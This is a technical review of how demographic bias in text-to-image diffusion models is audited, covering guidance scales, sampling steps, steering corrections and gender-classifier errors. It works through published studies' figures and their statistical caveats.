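An auditor could also use the scores to predict results without running the diffusion model. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, by Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, trains a small transformer to imitate how the gender score changes during denoising and uses it to predict the gender mix at guidance scales it was not trained on. The researchers call this a causal abstraction, meaning a simple model that should produce the same result as the detailed one when someone changes a chosen setting.

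The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 steps and three prompts, for a portrait of a lawyer, a friendly librarian in a library, and a lead scientist in a laboratory. For each prompt, they ran 1,000 seeds at guidance scales 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, decoded the latent at every step, and scored the resulting image with CLIP. The transformer was trained on 800 of the seeds. It takes up to 25 earlier scores, the step and the guidance scale as input, and predicts the mean and variance of the next change in the score. To simulate a run, it starts from the score of the initial noise and draws one change after another until it reaches a final score, without processing any images.

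The audit compares the average final score with a reference. Write $\rho(g)$ for the average masculine score at guidance scale $g$ and $\rho^*$ for the reference, here 0.5. The fairness gap is the distance between them, and the audit takes the largest gap over $K$ guidance scales:

$$\Phi=\max_{g}\,|\rho(g)-\rho^*|$$

With $N$ samples at each scale, Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent values can stray from its expectation, gives an interval of $\hat\Phi\pm\epsilon$ that holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$:

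$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\alpha)}{2N}}$$

The verdict depends on a tolerance, which Rahman and colleagues set at 0.10. The audit supports the claim of fairness if the whole interval lies at or below the tolerance, finds a violation if the whole interval lies above it, and is otherwise inconclusive. They drew 1,000 simulated samples per scale with $\alpha=0.10$. The width of their published intervals matches eight scales, which gives $\epsilon=0.050$. A model would therefore need an estimated gap below 0.05 at every scale to pass.

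The lawyer and librarian prompts both failed, with high masculine scores for lawyers and low ones for librarians. The scientist prompt was inconclusive. Adding StayFair, a method for reducing bias across guidance scales, changed none of the three verdicts.

### What the interval leaves out

The interval covers only the randomness of drawing 1,000 samples from the transformer. If the transformer models Stable Diffusion inaccurately, more samples will only narrow the interval around the wrong number. With a million samples per scale, $\epsilon$ would fall to 0.0016, but the transformer would still have been trained on only 800 seeds. The same formula gives $\epsilon = 0.056$ for 800 real images per scale.

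To measure the transformer's error, Rahman and colleagues ran the image model itself on the 200 remaining seeds at eight new guidance scales, from 2 to 20. They compared the real and simulated final scores by Wasserstein distance, the average amount the scores in one set would have to move to match the other. The distances ranged from 0.010 to 0.093. The averages of two sets of scores can't differ by more than the Wasserstein distance between the sets, so we can widen each interval by the largest distance for that prompt. The last column shows the widened intervals, capped at 0.5, the largest possible gap.

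| Prompt | Published interval | Verdict | Largest Wasserstein distance | Widened interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.367 to 0.468 | Violated | 0.056 | 0.311 to 0.500 |
| Librarian | 0.405 to 0.506 | Violated | 0.070 | 0.335 to 0.500 |
| Scientist | 0.068 to 0.168 | Inconclusive | 0.093 | 0 to 0.261 |

The widening doesn't change the verdicts. It is rough, since the distances come from 200 seeds and have their own sampling error, but the lawyer and librarian gaps are so large that this hardly matters. The transformer's error could decide the result only for the scientist prompt. Its estimated gap is about 0.118, already over the tolerance, so roughly 8,000 simulated samples per scale would change "inconclusive" to "violated" if the estimate stayed the same. That verdict couldn't be trusted, because the estimate could be off by up to 0.093.

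Rahman and colleagues report that 18 of the 24 combinations of prompt and scale passed a resampling test. For each combination, they repeatedly drew two random resamples from the real scores and measured the difference between them. A combination failed if the difference between the real and simulated scores was larger than 95% of those differences. Passing means only that 200 seeds didn't reveal a difference. A perfect imitation should pass about 95% of the time, or in about 23 of the 24 cases, so the six failures, all for the librarian and the scientist, suggest real errors. Rahman and colleagues also chose the transformer's 25-step memory by its performance at a guidance scale of 8, which is one of the test scales. Without that scale, 15 of 21 combinations pass.

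The mathematical guarantee applies only to guidance scales that occur in the training data. At those scales, a transformer that has learned the distribution of scores well enough will give the right answer. None of the eight test scales is among them, and four lie above the highest training scale, so accuracy at the test scales has to be measured. The experiments don't compare the transformer with an obvious alternative, a smooth curve through the average scores at the six measured scales, which would need neither a transformer nor intermediate scores.

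The interval also doesn't cover CLIP's errors. The audit averages CLIP scores instead of counting people, so an average of 0.92 could mean that 92% of the lawyers look like men, or that CLIP gives every lawyer in a suit a score of 0.92. Wu and colleagues found that suits and ties appeared almost exclusively with masculine prompts, so the second possibility is worth checking against human labels.

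### Whether the audit saves time

A full run of Stable Diffusion, with CLIP scoring of the finished image, took 5.035 seconds on average. A simulated run took 0.259 seconds, which is 19.4 times as fast. That comparison leaves out the cost of building the simulator. The 6,000 training and held-out runs for each prompt take about 8.4 hours at the same speed. If $n$ is the number of audit samples, the two methods cost the same when

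$$5.035\,n = 5.035\times 6{,}000 + 0.259\,n$$

which gives about 6,300 samples. The published audit drew 8,000 per prompt, 1,000 at each of eight scales. Generating 8,000 real images would take 11.2 hours, compared with 9.0 hours for the simulator. But testing the simulator at the new scales took another 1,600 real runs, which brings its total to 11.2 hours as well. At the size of the published audit, then, the method saves nothing.

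This estimate is still too favourable, because the 5.035 seconds include scoring only the finished image, while training needs a score at every step. If decoding and scoring one state took a tenth of a second, each training run would take twice as long and the break-even point would rise to about 12,600 samples. Validation and training the transformer would raise it further. Each new prompt also needs its own 6,000 runs, so the runs for one occupation can't be reused for another.

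For an audit of 50 guidance scales with 1,000 samples each, the simulator would take about 12 hours instead of 70. An audit seems unlikely to need that many scales, since the average score changes smoothly between them. For eight scales, generating the images directly is the better choice for an auditor with access to the model, because it takes the same time and avoids the simulator's error.

The method might suit an auditor without such access. Rahman and colleagues propose that the provider run the model and hand over the trajectories with their prompts, seeds and settings, and that the auditor do the scoring and training. The auditor should choose the seeds and rerun a few of them, since a provider who chose the seeds could pick ones that give a balanced mix.

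### Equal scores, different outcomes

Rahman and colleagues also tested whether the gender score captures everything about an intermediate state that affects the final image. They took pairs of runs with the same prompt and a guidance scale of 8, and kept those whose scores differed by less than 0.005 after 15 of the 50 steps. Both runs in a pair should have similar prospects if the score is sufficient. But their scores could differ by almost 0.1 just one step later, and the differences between their final scores covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, so two runs with nearly the same score at step 15 could end with a man in one picture and a woman in the other.

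Some of this spread could come from randomness in the sampler, but Rahman and colleagues attribute it to information that the score discards. The problem may be largely how they read the state. After 15 steps on Stable Diffusion's standard schedule, the image is at about 29% of its full strength, and they decoded the latent with the noise still in it. In Li and Chen's test with laboratory technicians, gender survived that much noise in most pictures. The model and prompt were different, but this suggests that the latent often contains the information and that CLIP can't detect it through the noise. An auditor could check by repeating the test with scores from the clean prediction or from a probe. If pairs with equal scores then ended up more alike, the original scores had missed information that was in the latent.

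The transformer may still predict the overall mix accurately without the discarded information, because it only has to reproduce how often each final score occurs. But without that information, an operator can't rely on this score to pick out the runs that need a change of prompt, and the transformer can't predict what such a change would do. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator may give different results from a faithful model of the process once somebody intervenes on an intermediate state.

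## How guidance, samplers and steering change the demographic mix

The demographic mix can change even when the model's weights stay the same. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share of lawyers who looked like men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% depending only on the number of denoising steps. The result of a bias audit therefore applies to the model with the sampling settings used. An auditor can also steer generation towards women at a chosen step. If this changes the mix of finished images, gender was still open to change at that step.

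### Step count and fresh noise

In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) trained small diffusion models on datasets with a known bias. In Biased MNIST, each handwritten digit is assigned a background colour, and a chosen share of the images, such as 90%, follow that rule. Multi-Color MNIST has separate colour rules for the left and right halves of the image. BFFHQ contains photographs of faces, with women making up 95% of the "young" faces and men 95% of the "old" ones. The researchers compared the share of generated images that followed the rule with the share in the training data.

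They also generated portraits of lawyers with Stable Diffusion 2.1, kept those with one clearly visible face, and asked a vision-language model whether the person was male. They didn't estimate the share of men among lawyers in the training data, so this experiment shows only how the mix changes. With deterministic DDIM sampling, the male share rose as the number of steps increased from 6 to 250. It rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell from 5.1% to 1.3%. If those figures come from the two ends of the range, with 5,990 and 673 images, the difference is about seven standard errors. Image quality levelled off early while the male share kept rising, so two settings that produce equally good pictures can give different mixes.

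Roos and colleagues report a larger change for a model of digits in two colours, where the share following the rule rose from 46% to 74% as the number of steps increased. Their caption gives the training share as 99.5%, which doesn't fit their description of the bias as amplified at high step counts, so the direction of this effect is better established than its size. The number of steps mattered in the digit models only if the sampler added fresh noise, but it mattered in Stable Diffusion even without fresh noise. They suggest that a sampler with few steps makes numerical errors early on, which send some runs towards rarer images. That might explain the result for Stable Diffusion, but not why deterministic sampling of the digit models was unaffected.

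They also suggest using a very large number of steps to reveal the distribution the model has learned, since that comes closest to solving the denoising equations exactly. For an audit of what users see, the deployed service's settings are the better choice.

For the digit models, the researchers used the sampler from NVIDIA's EDM framework, which can add a little fresh noise before each denoising step. Adding more noise increased the share of majority images, although they had expected it to produce more of the rare ones. They explain that most runs lead to a majority image, so a random jump is more likely to land on one. However, a remark in their appendix still recommends adding noise early to reduce bias.

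This explanation is incomplete because, with an exact denoiser, swaps in the two directions balance, as they do in the noise-and-denoise test. Fresh noise can change the mix only if the network or the sampler makes errors. The result suggests that the errors in these models favour the majority.

### Adding noise only within a chosen window

The EDM sampler can restrict fresh noise to a chosen range of noise levels, and Roos and colleagues used this to find when the background colour settles. They measured noise by its standard deviation $\sigma$, which starts at 80 and falls almost to 0. In a model of ten digits, trained on data where 90% followed the colour rule, fresh noise above $\sigma = 40$ or below $\sigma = 5$ made almost no difference to the mix. The effect came from the range in between, where the image has between 2.5% and 20% of its full strength. With the sampler's standard step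 spacing, this range lasts from about 12% to 42% of the way through the run.

Above this range, the colour is not yet settled, so extra noise has nothing to change, and below it the colour is too settled for a small disturbance to alter. In the unfinished pictures, the final colour of most digits became recognisable at about $\sigma = 15$, which supports this reading.

Unlike the noise-and-denoise test, this one depends on the model making errors, and it would find no window if denoising were exact. It also hasn't been tried on gender. Roos and colleagues ran it only on the background colour of 32-by-32-pixel digits and warn that the timing may be specific to that dataset. A colour that fills the background probably settles earlier than the gender of a face.

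### Why guidance favours one group

In most of the experiments, stronger guidance also increased the majority's share. That share could fall below its level in the training data at low guidance and few steps, and it rose above that level at high guidance. In the ten-digit model, however, strong guidance amplified the colour rule for six digits but weakened it for the other four, and the grey assigned to the digit 9 disappeared. Grey is in the middle of the colour range, close to the average of all the pictures, and guidance pushes images away from that average.

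Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, who are a different group from the Kim and colleagues who studied memorisation, explain the effect on gender in a similar way. Guidance aims to multiply the probability of each image by $r(x)^g$, where $r(x)$ measures how much better the image fits the prompt than it fits no prompt at all. The ratio of men to women then becomes

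$$\frac{P_g(\text{men})}{P_g(\text{women})}=\frac{P_0(\text{men})}{P_0(\text{women})}\times\frac{\mathbb E[r^g\mid\text{men}]}{\mathbb E[r^g\mid\text{women}]}$$

where $P_0$ is the mix at a guidance scale of zero. If $r$ has the same distribution for both groups, the last factor is 1 and guidance can't change the mix.

A simplified case shows what happens otherwise. Suppose $r$ is the same for all images of men and the same for all images of women. Write $L_\emptyset$ for the log-odds of a woman without a prompt and $L_1$ for the log-odds with the prompt at $g=1$. The formula for guidance then applies directly to the log-odds:

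$$L_g=L_\emptyset+g\,(L_1-L_\emptyset)$$

If 63% of the people a model generates are women without a prompt and 50% are women with one, a guidance scale of 4 reduces the share of women to about 17%, because guidance exaggerates the difference between the two shares. The mix stays the same only when the two shares are equal. The 17% figure illustrates the mechanism and isn't a prediction, since real images vary within each group and guided sampling doesn't exactly follow the target distribution assumed here.

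Kim and colleagues found such a turning point in real models when they compared low and high guidance for 25 occupations with four wordings of the prompt. In FLUX.2, if women made up less than about 63% of the images for an occupation at low guidance, their share tended to fall as guidance increased. In Stable Diffusion 3, the turning point was 61%. As a result, FLUX.2 exaggerated the majority in 96.2% of cases where men are the majority in the US workforce, but in only 39.6% of cases where women are.

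The researchers infer that both models' unprompted predictions lean towards women. The turning point is only a rough guide to this lean, because in their experiment with coloured digits it was 45% when the true average was 50%. They also tested whether the lean causes the asymmetry by shifting the encoding of the empty prompt towards "male". The turning point moved to 50% in FLUX.2 and 52% in Stable Diffusion 3, as expected if the lean is the cause.

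The coloured digits give the clearest evidence that guidance can set the direction of the change. A separate classifier provided the guidance. When Kim and colleagues replaced it with one trained on data with the colours reversed, the same diffusion model's outputs shifted in the opposite direction as guidance increased. With classifier-free guidance instead, about two thirds of the change happened between the two lowest scales, so an audit that starts at a scale of 5 could miss most of the effect.

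### Separating guidance from the model's own bias

Kim and colleagues divide the total bias at guidance scale $g$ into two parts. $Q_g$ is the share of a group at that scale, $T$ is the target share, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference scale:

$$Q_g-T=\underbrace{(Q_g-Q_{g_{\text{ref}}})}_{\text{guidance bias}}+\underbrace{(Q_{g_{\text{ref}}}-T)}_{\text{model bias}}$$

For an ordinary model, the reference scale is 1. If surgeons are 60% men at $g=1$ and 85% men at $g=4$, and the target is 50%, the model bias is 10 points and the guidance bias is 25. With a target of 70%, the model bias becomes −10 points and partly cancels the guidance bias, which doesn't depend on the target. This split is true by definition, so it measures how much the mix changes with guidance but doesn't explain why.

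The StayFair correction replaces the empty prompt with one shifted along the direction from "female" to "male". For each prompt, it searches for the shift size that makes the gender mix at the lowest and highest guidance scales as similar as possible. Tests covered 33 occupations at five guidance scales. In FLUX.2, the average gap between the highest and lowest share of women fell from 15.9 to 8.4 percentage points. The average distance from an even split at the worst scale fell from 44.3 to 36.0 points in FLUX.2, from 43.0 to 36.6 in Stable Diffusion 3, and from 32.5 to 30.8 in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Scores for image quality and prompt matching hardly changed.

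The gap between the highest and lowest share overstates the effect of guidance, because five samples of 100 images will differ by chance. For an occupation with 15% women, the expected gap from chance alone is about 8 points. The remaining 8.4 points could be mostly sampling error, though using the same seeds at every scale would reduce that error.

StayFair keeps the mix steadier, but the mix can still be very uneven. This is probably why it didn't change the verdicts for lawyers and librarians in the audit that used a transformer to imitate gender scores. Conversely, a model balanced at one guidance scale can become uneven at others. Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned for an even gender mix at a scale of 7.5, still varied by 19.3 points between scales of 2.5 and 12.5. Fine-tuning it at random scales reduced the variation to 12.0 points but increased the average bias from 14.1 to 16.5. A claim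 that a model has been "debiased" therefore needs to include the guidance scale.

The split also requires a model that makes separate predictions with and without the prompt. By default, FLUX.1-dev makes only the prediction with the prompt, so there is no empty prompt to shift.

### Steering as a test of a denoising step

To test whether a denoising step affects the gender mix, an auditor can generate images from a set of seeds, repeat the runs with a push towards one gender at that step, and compare the results. If the mix changes, the step can influence gender. If it doesn't, gender may already be fixed by then, the push may have been too weak, or later steps may have undone it.

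*FairGen* comes closest to this design. At each chosen step, it computes one noise prediction for a prompt that names a woman and another for a prompt that names a man, and mixes the difference into the ordinary prediction. A record of earlier images determines whether to push towards men or women. The researchers applied this to Stable Diffusion 2 during different quarters of the run:

| Steps with steering | Gender bias score | Reduction | Match with prompt |
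|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | – | 0.276 |
| First quarter | 0.496 | 32% | 0.283 |
| Middle quarter | 0.231 | 69% | 0.270 |
| Last quarter | 0.276 | 62% | 0.257 |

The paper defines the bias score as the average distance between the actual and target shares, which can't exceed 0.5 when the target is 50%. Some of the published scores are higher than that, so they must use a different scale. They can be compared with each other but not converted into percentages of men and women.

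The researchers explain the first-quarter result by saying that later steps weaken the early push. This is plausible because the neutral prompt influences the image for the remaining three quarters of the run, and if that prompt favours men, guidance keeps pushing the image towards men. An auditor could test this by steering early and then lowering the guidance scale for the rest of the run. If the effect of the early push lasted longer, guidance would be at least partly responsible for undoing it.

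The strong result in the last quarter is more surprising, since the person's overall shape should be clear by then. Late steering might change only details such as make-up or facial hair, which could be enough to change the label.

Chen and colleagues steered FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 with FAIRFLOW. They learned a direction for each attribute from pairs of prompts, such as one for a male and one for a female doctor, and added it to the image activations in four layers of FLUX.1-dev and six of Stable Diffusion 3. They steered only early in denoising, at noise fractions from 1.0 to 0.7. This worked, but they didn't compare it with steering later, so a later window might work better.

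The effect of *Fair Diffusion* (2023), a well-known correction, can depend heavily on the model and its settings. The method adds a second push to the ordinary guidance for prompts listed in a lookup table as needing it. In the *FairGen* tests, it barely changed the gender score in Stable Diffusion 2, from 0.734 to 0.714, but reduced it from 0.730 to 0.452 in SDXL. Chen and colleagues found that it balanced gender in Stable Diffusion 3 slightly better than FAIRFLOW did, but cut the image quality score from 0.749 to 0.484. Kim and colleagues found that it weakens at high guidance scales, where the push from the text prompt overwhelms it.

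### Editing the network's activations

Two other methods edit the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion's network, the layer where its internal representation is smallest. Shi and colleagues' DiffLens uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the bottleneck's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. A classifier then identifies the features that most affect its prediction of gender, age or race, and DiffLens strengthens or weakens them by the same factor at every denoising step.

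*Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Vardhana, Lolla and Biswas) presents SelfDebias, a method that uses no demographic labels. SelfDebias generates 2,000 images from a prompt and groups them by similarity. For a prompt about a face, the two main groups correspond to men and women. While generating a new batch, the method estimates from the activations how the images will divide between the groups, then adjusts the activations to make the division more even.

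The studies use different measures of balance. FAIRFLOW's score for two groups is $F=1-2|p-\tfrac12|$, where $p$ is the share of one group, and DiffLens and SelfDebias use the distance $D=\sqrt2\,|p-\tfrac12|$. Converting both into the share of the larger gender makes the results easier to read:

| Method | Model | Published gender score, before and after | Larger gender's share, before and after |
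|---|---|---|---|
| FAIRFLOW | FLUX.1-dev | 0.084 to 0.600 | 96% to 70% |
| FAIRFLOW | Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.113 to 0.597 | 94% to 70% |
| DiffLens | Stable Diffusion | 0.564 to 0.046 | 90% to 53% |
| SelfDebias | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.317 to 0.009 | 72% to 51% |

The table can't be used to rank the methods because their tests differed. FAIRFLOW's test covered 100 occupations and DiffLens's covered four, while the SelfDebias result is for faces in general. Chen and colleagues also generated only six images per prompt, and six images often split unevenly by chance. If they scored each occupation separately, even a perfectly balanced model would average only about 0.69, and FAIRFLOW came closer to an even mix than the 70% figure suggests.

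DiffLens was less successful with race than with gender. It reduced the distance for race from 0.558 to 0.401, while a fine-tuned model reached 0.198. SelfDebias also worked on prompts other than the one used to prepare it. Using groups found from "a photo of a person", it reduced a measure of gender skew from 0.78 to 0.18 for doctors and from 0.86 to 0.06 for librarians.

DiffLens makes the same edit throughout the run, and the main SelfDebias experiments don't compare different steps, so neither study shows when during denoising the gender of the person in the image is determined. An auditor could test this with either method by applying the edit during one part of the run at a time.

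### Comparing the reported timings

The published timings for gender seem to disagree, but they describe different things:

| Study | Model | What happens to gender | Share of the run completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Chen | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | A finished portrait stops keeping its gender label when noised and denoised | 16–20% |
| Görgün and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | A new word in the prompt stops changing it reliably | Around the middle |
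| *FairGen* | Stable Diffusion 2 | Steering works best, out of three quarters tested | About 38–62% |
| Chen and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3 | Steering works in a window chosen beforehand | About 0–56% |

The last row assumes the scheduler released with Stable Diffusion 3, which reaches a noise fraction of 0.7 only after more than half of the steps.

Noise levels give a fairer comparison. At the end of FAIRFLOW's window, the image signal is 0.43 times as strong as the noise. Stable Diffusion 2 reaches that ratio about 39% of the way through its run, well past the first quarter. The ratio at the end of that quarter is about 0.25. FAIRFLOW's "early" window therefore extends slightly into *FairGen*'s "middle" one. Both results would make sense if gender were easiest to steer between about 25% and 40% of the way through a Stable Diffusion 2 run, a range that *FairGen* mostly didn't test.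 This comparison is still approximate, because the two models compress images differently and the same ratio may leave different features visible.

Li and Chen's window falls within the quarter where steering worked worst. The two results are compatible because their test shows only when the default outcome becomes predictable, and that outcome can still change. A later push leaves the prompt less time to reverse it, though the image is also harder to change by then. The best time to steer could therefore come well after gender first becomes predictable.

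To settle the question, researchers would have to divide one model's run into, say, ten ranges of noise level and apply a push of the same size in each, keeping the prompts, seeds, guidance and labeller the same. With 400 images for each range, the standard error of each share would be at most 2.5 percentage points, small enough to detect differences as large as those *FairGen* appears to have found.

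### Why a correction doesn't reveal the cause

Steering can balance a model's output whether the bias came from the training photographs, the text encoder or guidance, so its success doesn't identify the source. *FairGen* chooses a gender for each image and pushes the run towards it, and DiffLens also chooses at random which group's features to strengthen. If the images match these choices, the mix becomes even. Adding "female" to half of the prompts could have the same effect, but that wouldn't show that the missing word caused the bias.

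In FAIRFLOW's control experiment, steering the selected layers of Stable Diffusion 3 raised the gender score from 0.113 to 0.597, but steering randomly chosen layers raised it to 0.430. About two thirds of the improvement therefore didn't depend on finding the right layers. The selected layers outperformed both the random layers and the lowest-ranked ones, which supports the claim that they give better control, but not that the bias originates there. DiffLens passed a stricter test of this kind on a model of celebrity faces. Editing the features identified by the classifier reduced the distance from an even mix from 0.226 to 0.002, while editing the most active features increased it to 0.303. This shows which features control gender in the pictures, but not why the model produces more of one gender.

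Testing a suspected cause requires changing it. Kim and colleagues reversed the classifier's training data in the coloured-digit experiment, and the effect of guidance reversed too. To test the image model's training data in the same way, an auditor could train two small models on the same portraits, with the gender proportions reversed for the second, and compare their mixes at every guidance scale. To test the text encoder, the auditor could replace the encoding of "surgeon" with one equally close to "man" and "woman", leave the rest of the model unchanged, and count the generated surgeons by gender again.

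## Errors in labelling people and choosing a baseline

An auditor measuring demographic bias compares the mix of people in the images with a reference mix, and can get either one wrong. Attribute classifiers mislabel some people, often at a higher rate in one group than in another. The same images can count as biased towards men or towards women, depending on the reference mix.

### How labelling mistakes distort a count

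Let $p$ be the true share of men in a set of images, $a_1$ the classifier's accuracy on men and $a_0$ its accuracy on women. The images it labels "man" are the men it gets right and the women it gets wrong:

$$\text{observed share}=p\,a_1+(1-p)(1-a_0)$$

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, tested seven gender classifiers on generated images that two people had labelled by hand. Face++, a commercial face-analysis service, was right about 98.12% of the men but only 77.06% of the women. If a model generated men and women equally often, Face++ would report

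$$0.5\times0.9812+0.5\times0.2294=0.605$$

and the balanced model would seem to favour men by 60.5% to 39.5%. The overall accuracy of Face++, 91.58%, hides the problem because most of the test images showed men. An auditor who knows both accuracies can solve the formula for $p$ and recover the true share:

$$p=\frac{\text{observed share}-(1-a_0)}{a_1+a_0-1}=\frac{0.605-0.229}{0.752}=0.5$$

Men mislabelled as women and women mislabelled as men cancel out in the count at only one mix of men and women. CLIP labelled about 97.45% of the men and 90.15% of the women correctly in the same test, so its errors cancel out when 79% of the people are men. At any other mix, the errors shift the measured share of men towards 79%, so an even mix is measured as 54% men and a mix of 90% men is measured as 89%.

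Comparing two shares is safer than relying on one. If the labelling accuracies $a_1$ and $a_0$ are the same for both sets of images, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by $a_1+a_0-1$, which is 0.88 for CLIP. A steering test would then understate a change in the demographic mix by about 12%, but labelling errors wouldn't create an apparent change where there was none.

### Correcting the count

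Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, showed that even accurate classifiers can give misleading counts. They paid people to label about 9,000 faces from each of two older image generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. On the StyleGAN2 faces, a classifier with about 97% accuracy underestimated the share of women by 3.2 percentage points (5% of the true share), and one with 86% accuracy was wrong by 11 points.

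Their correction, CLEAM (classifier error-aware measurement), averages the observed share over 30 batches of 400 images and solves the formula for the true share. It corrects both ends of the confidence interval in the same way. The Stable Diffusion prompts in the table all begin with "A photo with the face of".

| Images | Classifier | True share of women | Uncorrected | With CLEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
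| StyleGAN2 | ResNet-18 | 64.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| StyleGAN2 | VGG-16 | 64.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| Stable Diffusion, "an individual" | CLIP | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% |
| Stable Diffusion, "a human being" | CLIP | 26.2% | 27.7% | 26.3% |
| Stable Diffusion, "one person" | CLIP | 22.6% | 24.1% | 23.0% |
| Stable Diffusion, "a person" | CLIP | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% |

Recomputing the correction from the published accuracies gives results that differ from these by up to one percentage point, but they are still much closer to the true shares than the uncorrected figures are.

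Teo and colleagues argue that such errors cast doubt on earlier fairness methods, which reported improvements of 2.35% or less over their competitors. This slightly overstates the problem, because two methods scored with the same classifier share much of its error.

Errors in the estimated accuracies carry over into the corrected share. If an auditor estimates $a_0$ as 90% from 100 hand-labelled images of women, the standard error is 3 points. For a balanced model, this adds an error of about 1.7 points to the corrected share, and generating more images does not reduce it.

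A labeller's accuracy measured on one set of pictures may also not apply to another. Teo and colleagues measured accuracy on photographs of celebrities and found that it carried over well to generated close-ups. An error rate from the FairFace dataset of photographs, however, does not fit Roos and colleagues' portraits of lawyers. The researchers labelled these with the vision-language model LLaVA, which identified only 1.3% as women at the highest step counts. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a LLaVA model mislabelled 2.5% of men in FairFace. At that rate, mistakes alone would produce more "women" than LLaVA reported, and the corrected share of women would be negative. LLaVA must be more accurate on the portraits, which the researchers had filtered for clearly visible faces. An auditor should therefore measure accuracy on a hand-labelled sample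 of the images under audit.

### When the image is unfinished

Classifiers do worse on noisy or blurred pictures. Suppose that 90% of a model's runs end with a man and that, at some early step, a classifier is right 60% of the time for both groups:

$$0.9\times0.6+0.1\times0.4=0.58$$

Labelling errors can make a strong skew appear slight. If a classifier choosing between two groups is only 50% accurate, its labels are guesses, and it will put about half the images in each group whatever the model generates. In *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo and Cheung (2021) found that weaker classifiers made very skewed mixes look more even, which they called the "pinching effect". They tested this on ordinary face photographs, not unfinished images.

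A classifier may also favour one answer when images are unclear. In Lyu and colleagues' test, a CLIP variant designed to set aside uncertain images correctly labelled 96.47% of the men but only 37.38% of the women. It would label an even mix of men and women as 80% men. If a classifier favoured one gender in the same way on blurred faces, its labels would show a skew in the earliest denoising steps even if the diffusion model were balanced.

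With a fixed prompt and settings, if 90% of runs end with a man, the chance of ending with a man, averaged over all runs, is 90% at every step. Early on, each run may have about that chance, while later most runs are nearly certain to end one way or the other. A curve that climbs from 58% to 90% men during denoising therefore reflects changes in how well each intermediate state predicts its own outcome and how much of that information the classifier can detect, rather than a growing bias.

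To find out why an early count is near parity, an auditor can calibrate the classifier at each noise level:

1. Take finished portraits with hand-checked labels.
2. Add noise up to the level in question and compute the clean prediction.
3. Label the clean predictions and work out $a_1$ and $a_0$.

If $a_1+a_0-1$ is close to zero, the early count provides almost no information about the model. Low accuracy could mean that the classifier missed a gender that was already settled, or that the noise had erased the gender itself, as it eventually did in the laboratory-technician experiment. Finishing each saved state several times with a random sampler distinguishes the two explanations. If nearly all the finished images from a state show the same gender, it was already settled and the classifier missed it.

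An auditor can instead correct the counts from early denoising steps, but the corrected estimates are much less precise. When the classifier is 60% accurate, the correction formula divides by 0.2, so 1,000 images give a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, compared with 2 points for finished images and a perfect classifier.

Finished images can also be mislabelled if they are rough. If LLaVA mislabelled 4% of the men in Roos and colleagues' roughest portraits and almost none in the best, this alone could explain the rise in male lawyers with more denoising steps. However, the rise continued after image quality had levelled off, so labelling errors probably don't explain all of it.

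### How accurate common classifiers are

CLIP's accuracy depends heavily on the test. For *BiasIG* (2026), ten trained annotators labelled 1,000 generated images spread across sexes, races and age groups, and CLIP did much worse on these than in the earlier tests. The table also includes BLIP-2, a vision-language model.

| Classifier | Test images | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Celebrity photographs | 98.7% | – | – |
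| CLIP | Lyu and colleagues' generated images | 95.5% | – | – |
| CLIP | BiasIG's generated images | 87.2% | 71.4% | 37.9% |
| BLIP-2 | BiasIG's generated images | 97.4% | 77.1% | 69.6% |
| LLaVA | FairFace photographs | 96.1% | 56.5% | – |

Further training helps. The *BiasIG* researchers trained another vision-language model on 195,028 FairFace photographs and raised its overall accuracy to 97.93%.

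A classifier also needs to leave ambiguous images unlabelled. In 12.48% of Lyu and colleagues' 6,000 images, people couldn't assign a gender, for example because the image showed several people or only someone's back. CLIP labelled all of these. A common remedy is to discard any image for which CLIP's confidence is below 90%, but this also removed 80.9% of the clear images. For one model, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, it gave a bias score of 0.801, when the true value was 0.631.

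That score averages the absolute gap between men and women over many prompts, so it is too high when each prompt has few images. A balanced prompt scores 0.18 on average with 20 images and 0.38 with four. The cut-off left only three or four of the 20 images per prompt, which may account for part of the overestimate. Combining CLIP with a face detector and a filter for multiple people worked much better, with errors of at most 1.23%.

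Many audits check their classifier only lightly. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) used DeepFace to label 8,100 images and found 76.4% men. One researcher checked 50 images and agreed with 48 of the labels. That result is compatible with true agreement of about 86% to 99%, and the sample probably included only about a dozen women. The researchers acknowledge this weakness but argue that classifier error can't explain the skew. The formula supports them, because DeepFace would have to mislabel more than half of the women for an even mix to appear as 76.4% men. Even if it mislabelled women as often as Face++, the true share of men would still be about 71%.

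*EquiSteer* (2026) has a more thorough design. Two people labelled 600 images without seeing CLIP's answers, and the researchers then recalculated the gender gap with other classifiers to see whether CLIP's mistakes shifted the gap in one direction.

### What appearance can't settle

A generated person has no gender or ethnicity apart from what viewers perceive, so a classifier's accuracy is its agreement with human viewers. Those viewers don't always agree with each other. Lyu and colleagues' two annotators reached a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The classifiers in their test also have only two gender labels, "male" and "female", so they label an androgynous face as one or the other. An audit that uses them can't measure how often a model depicts non-binary people.

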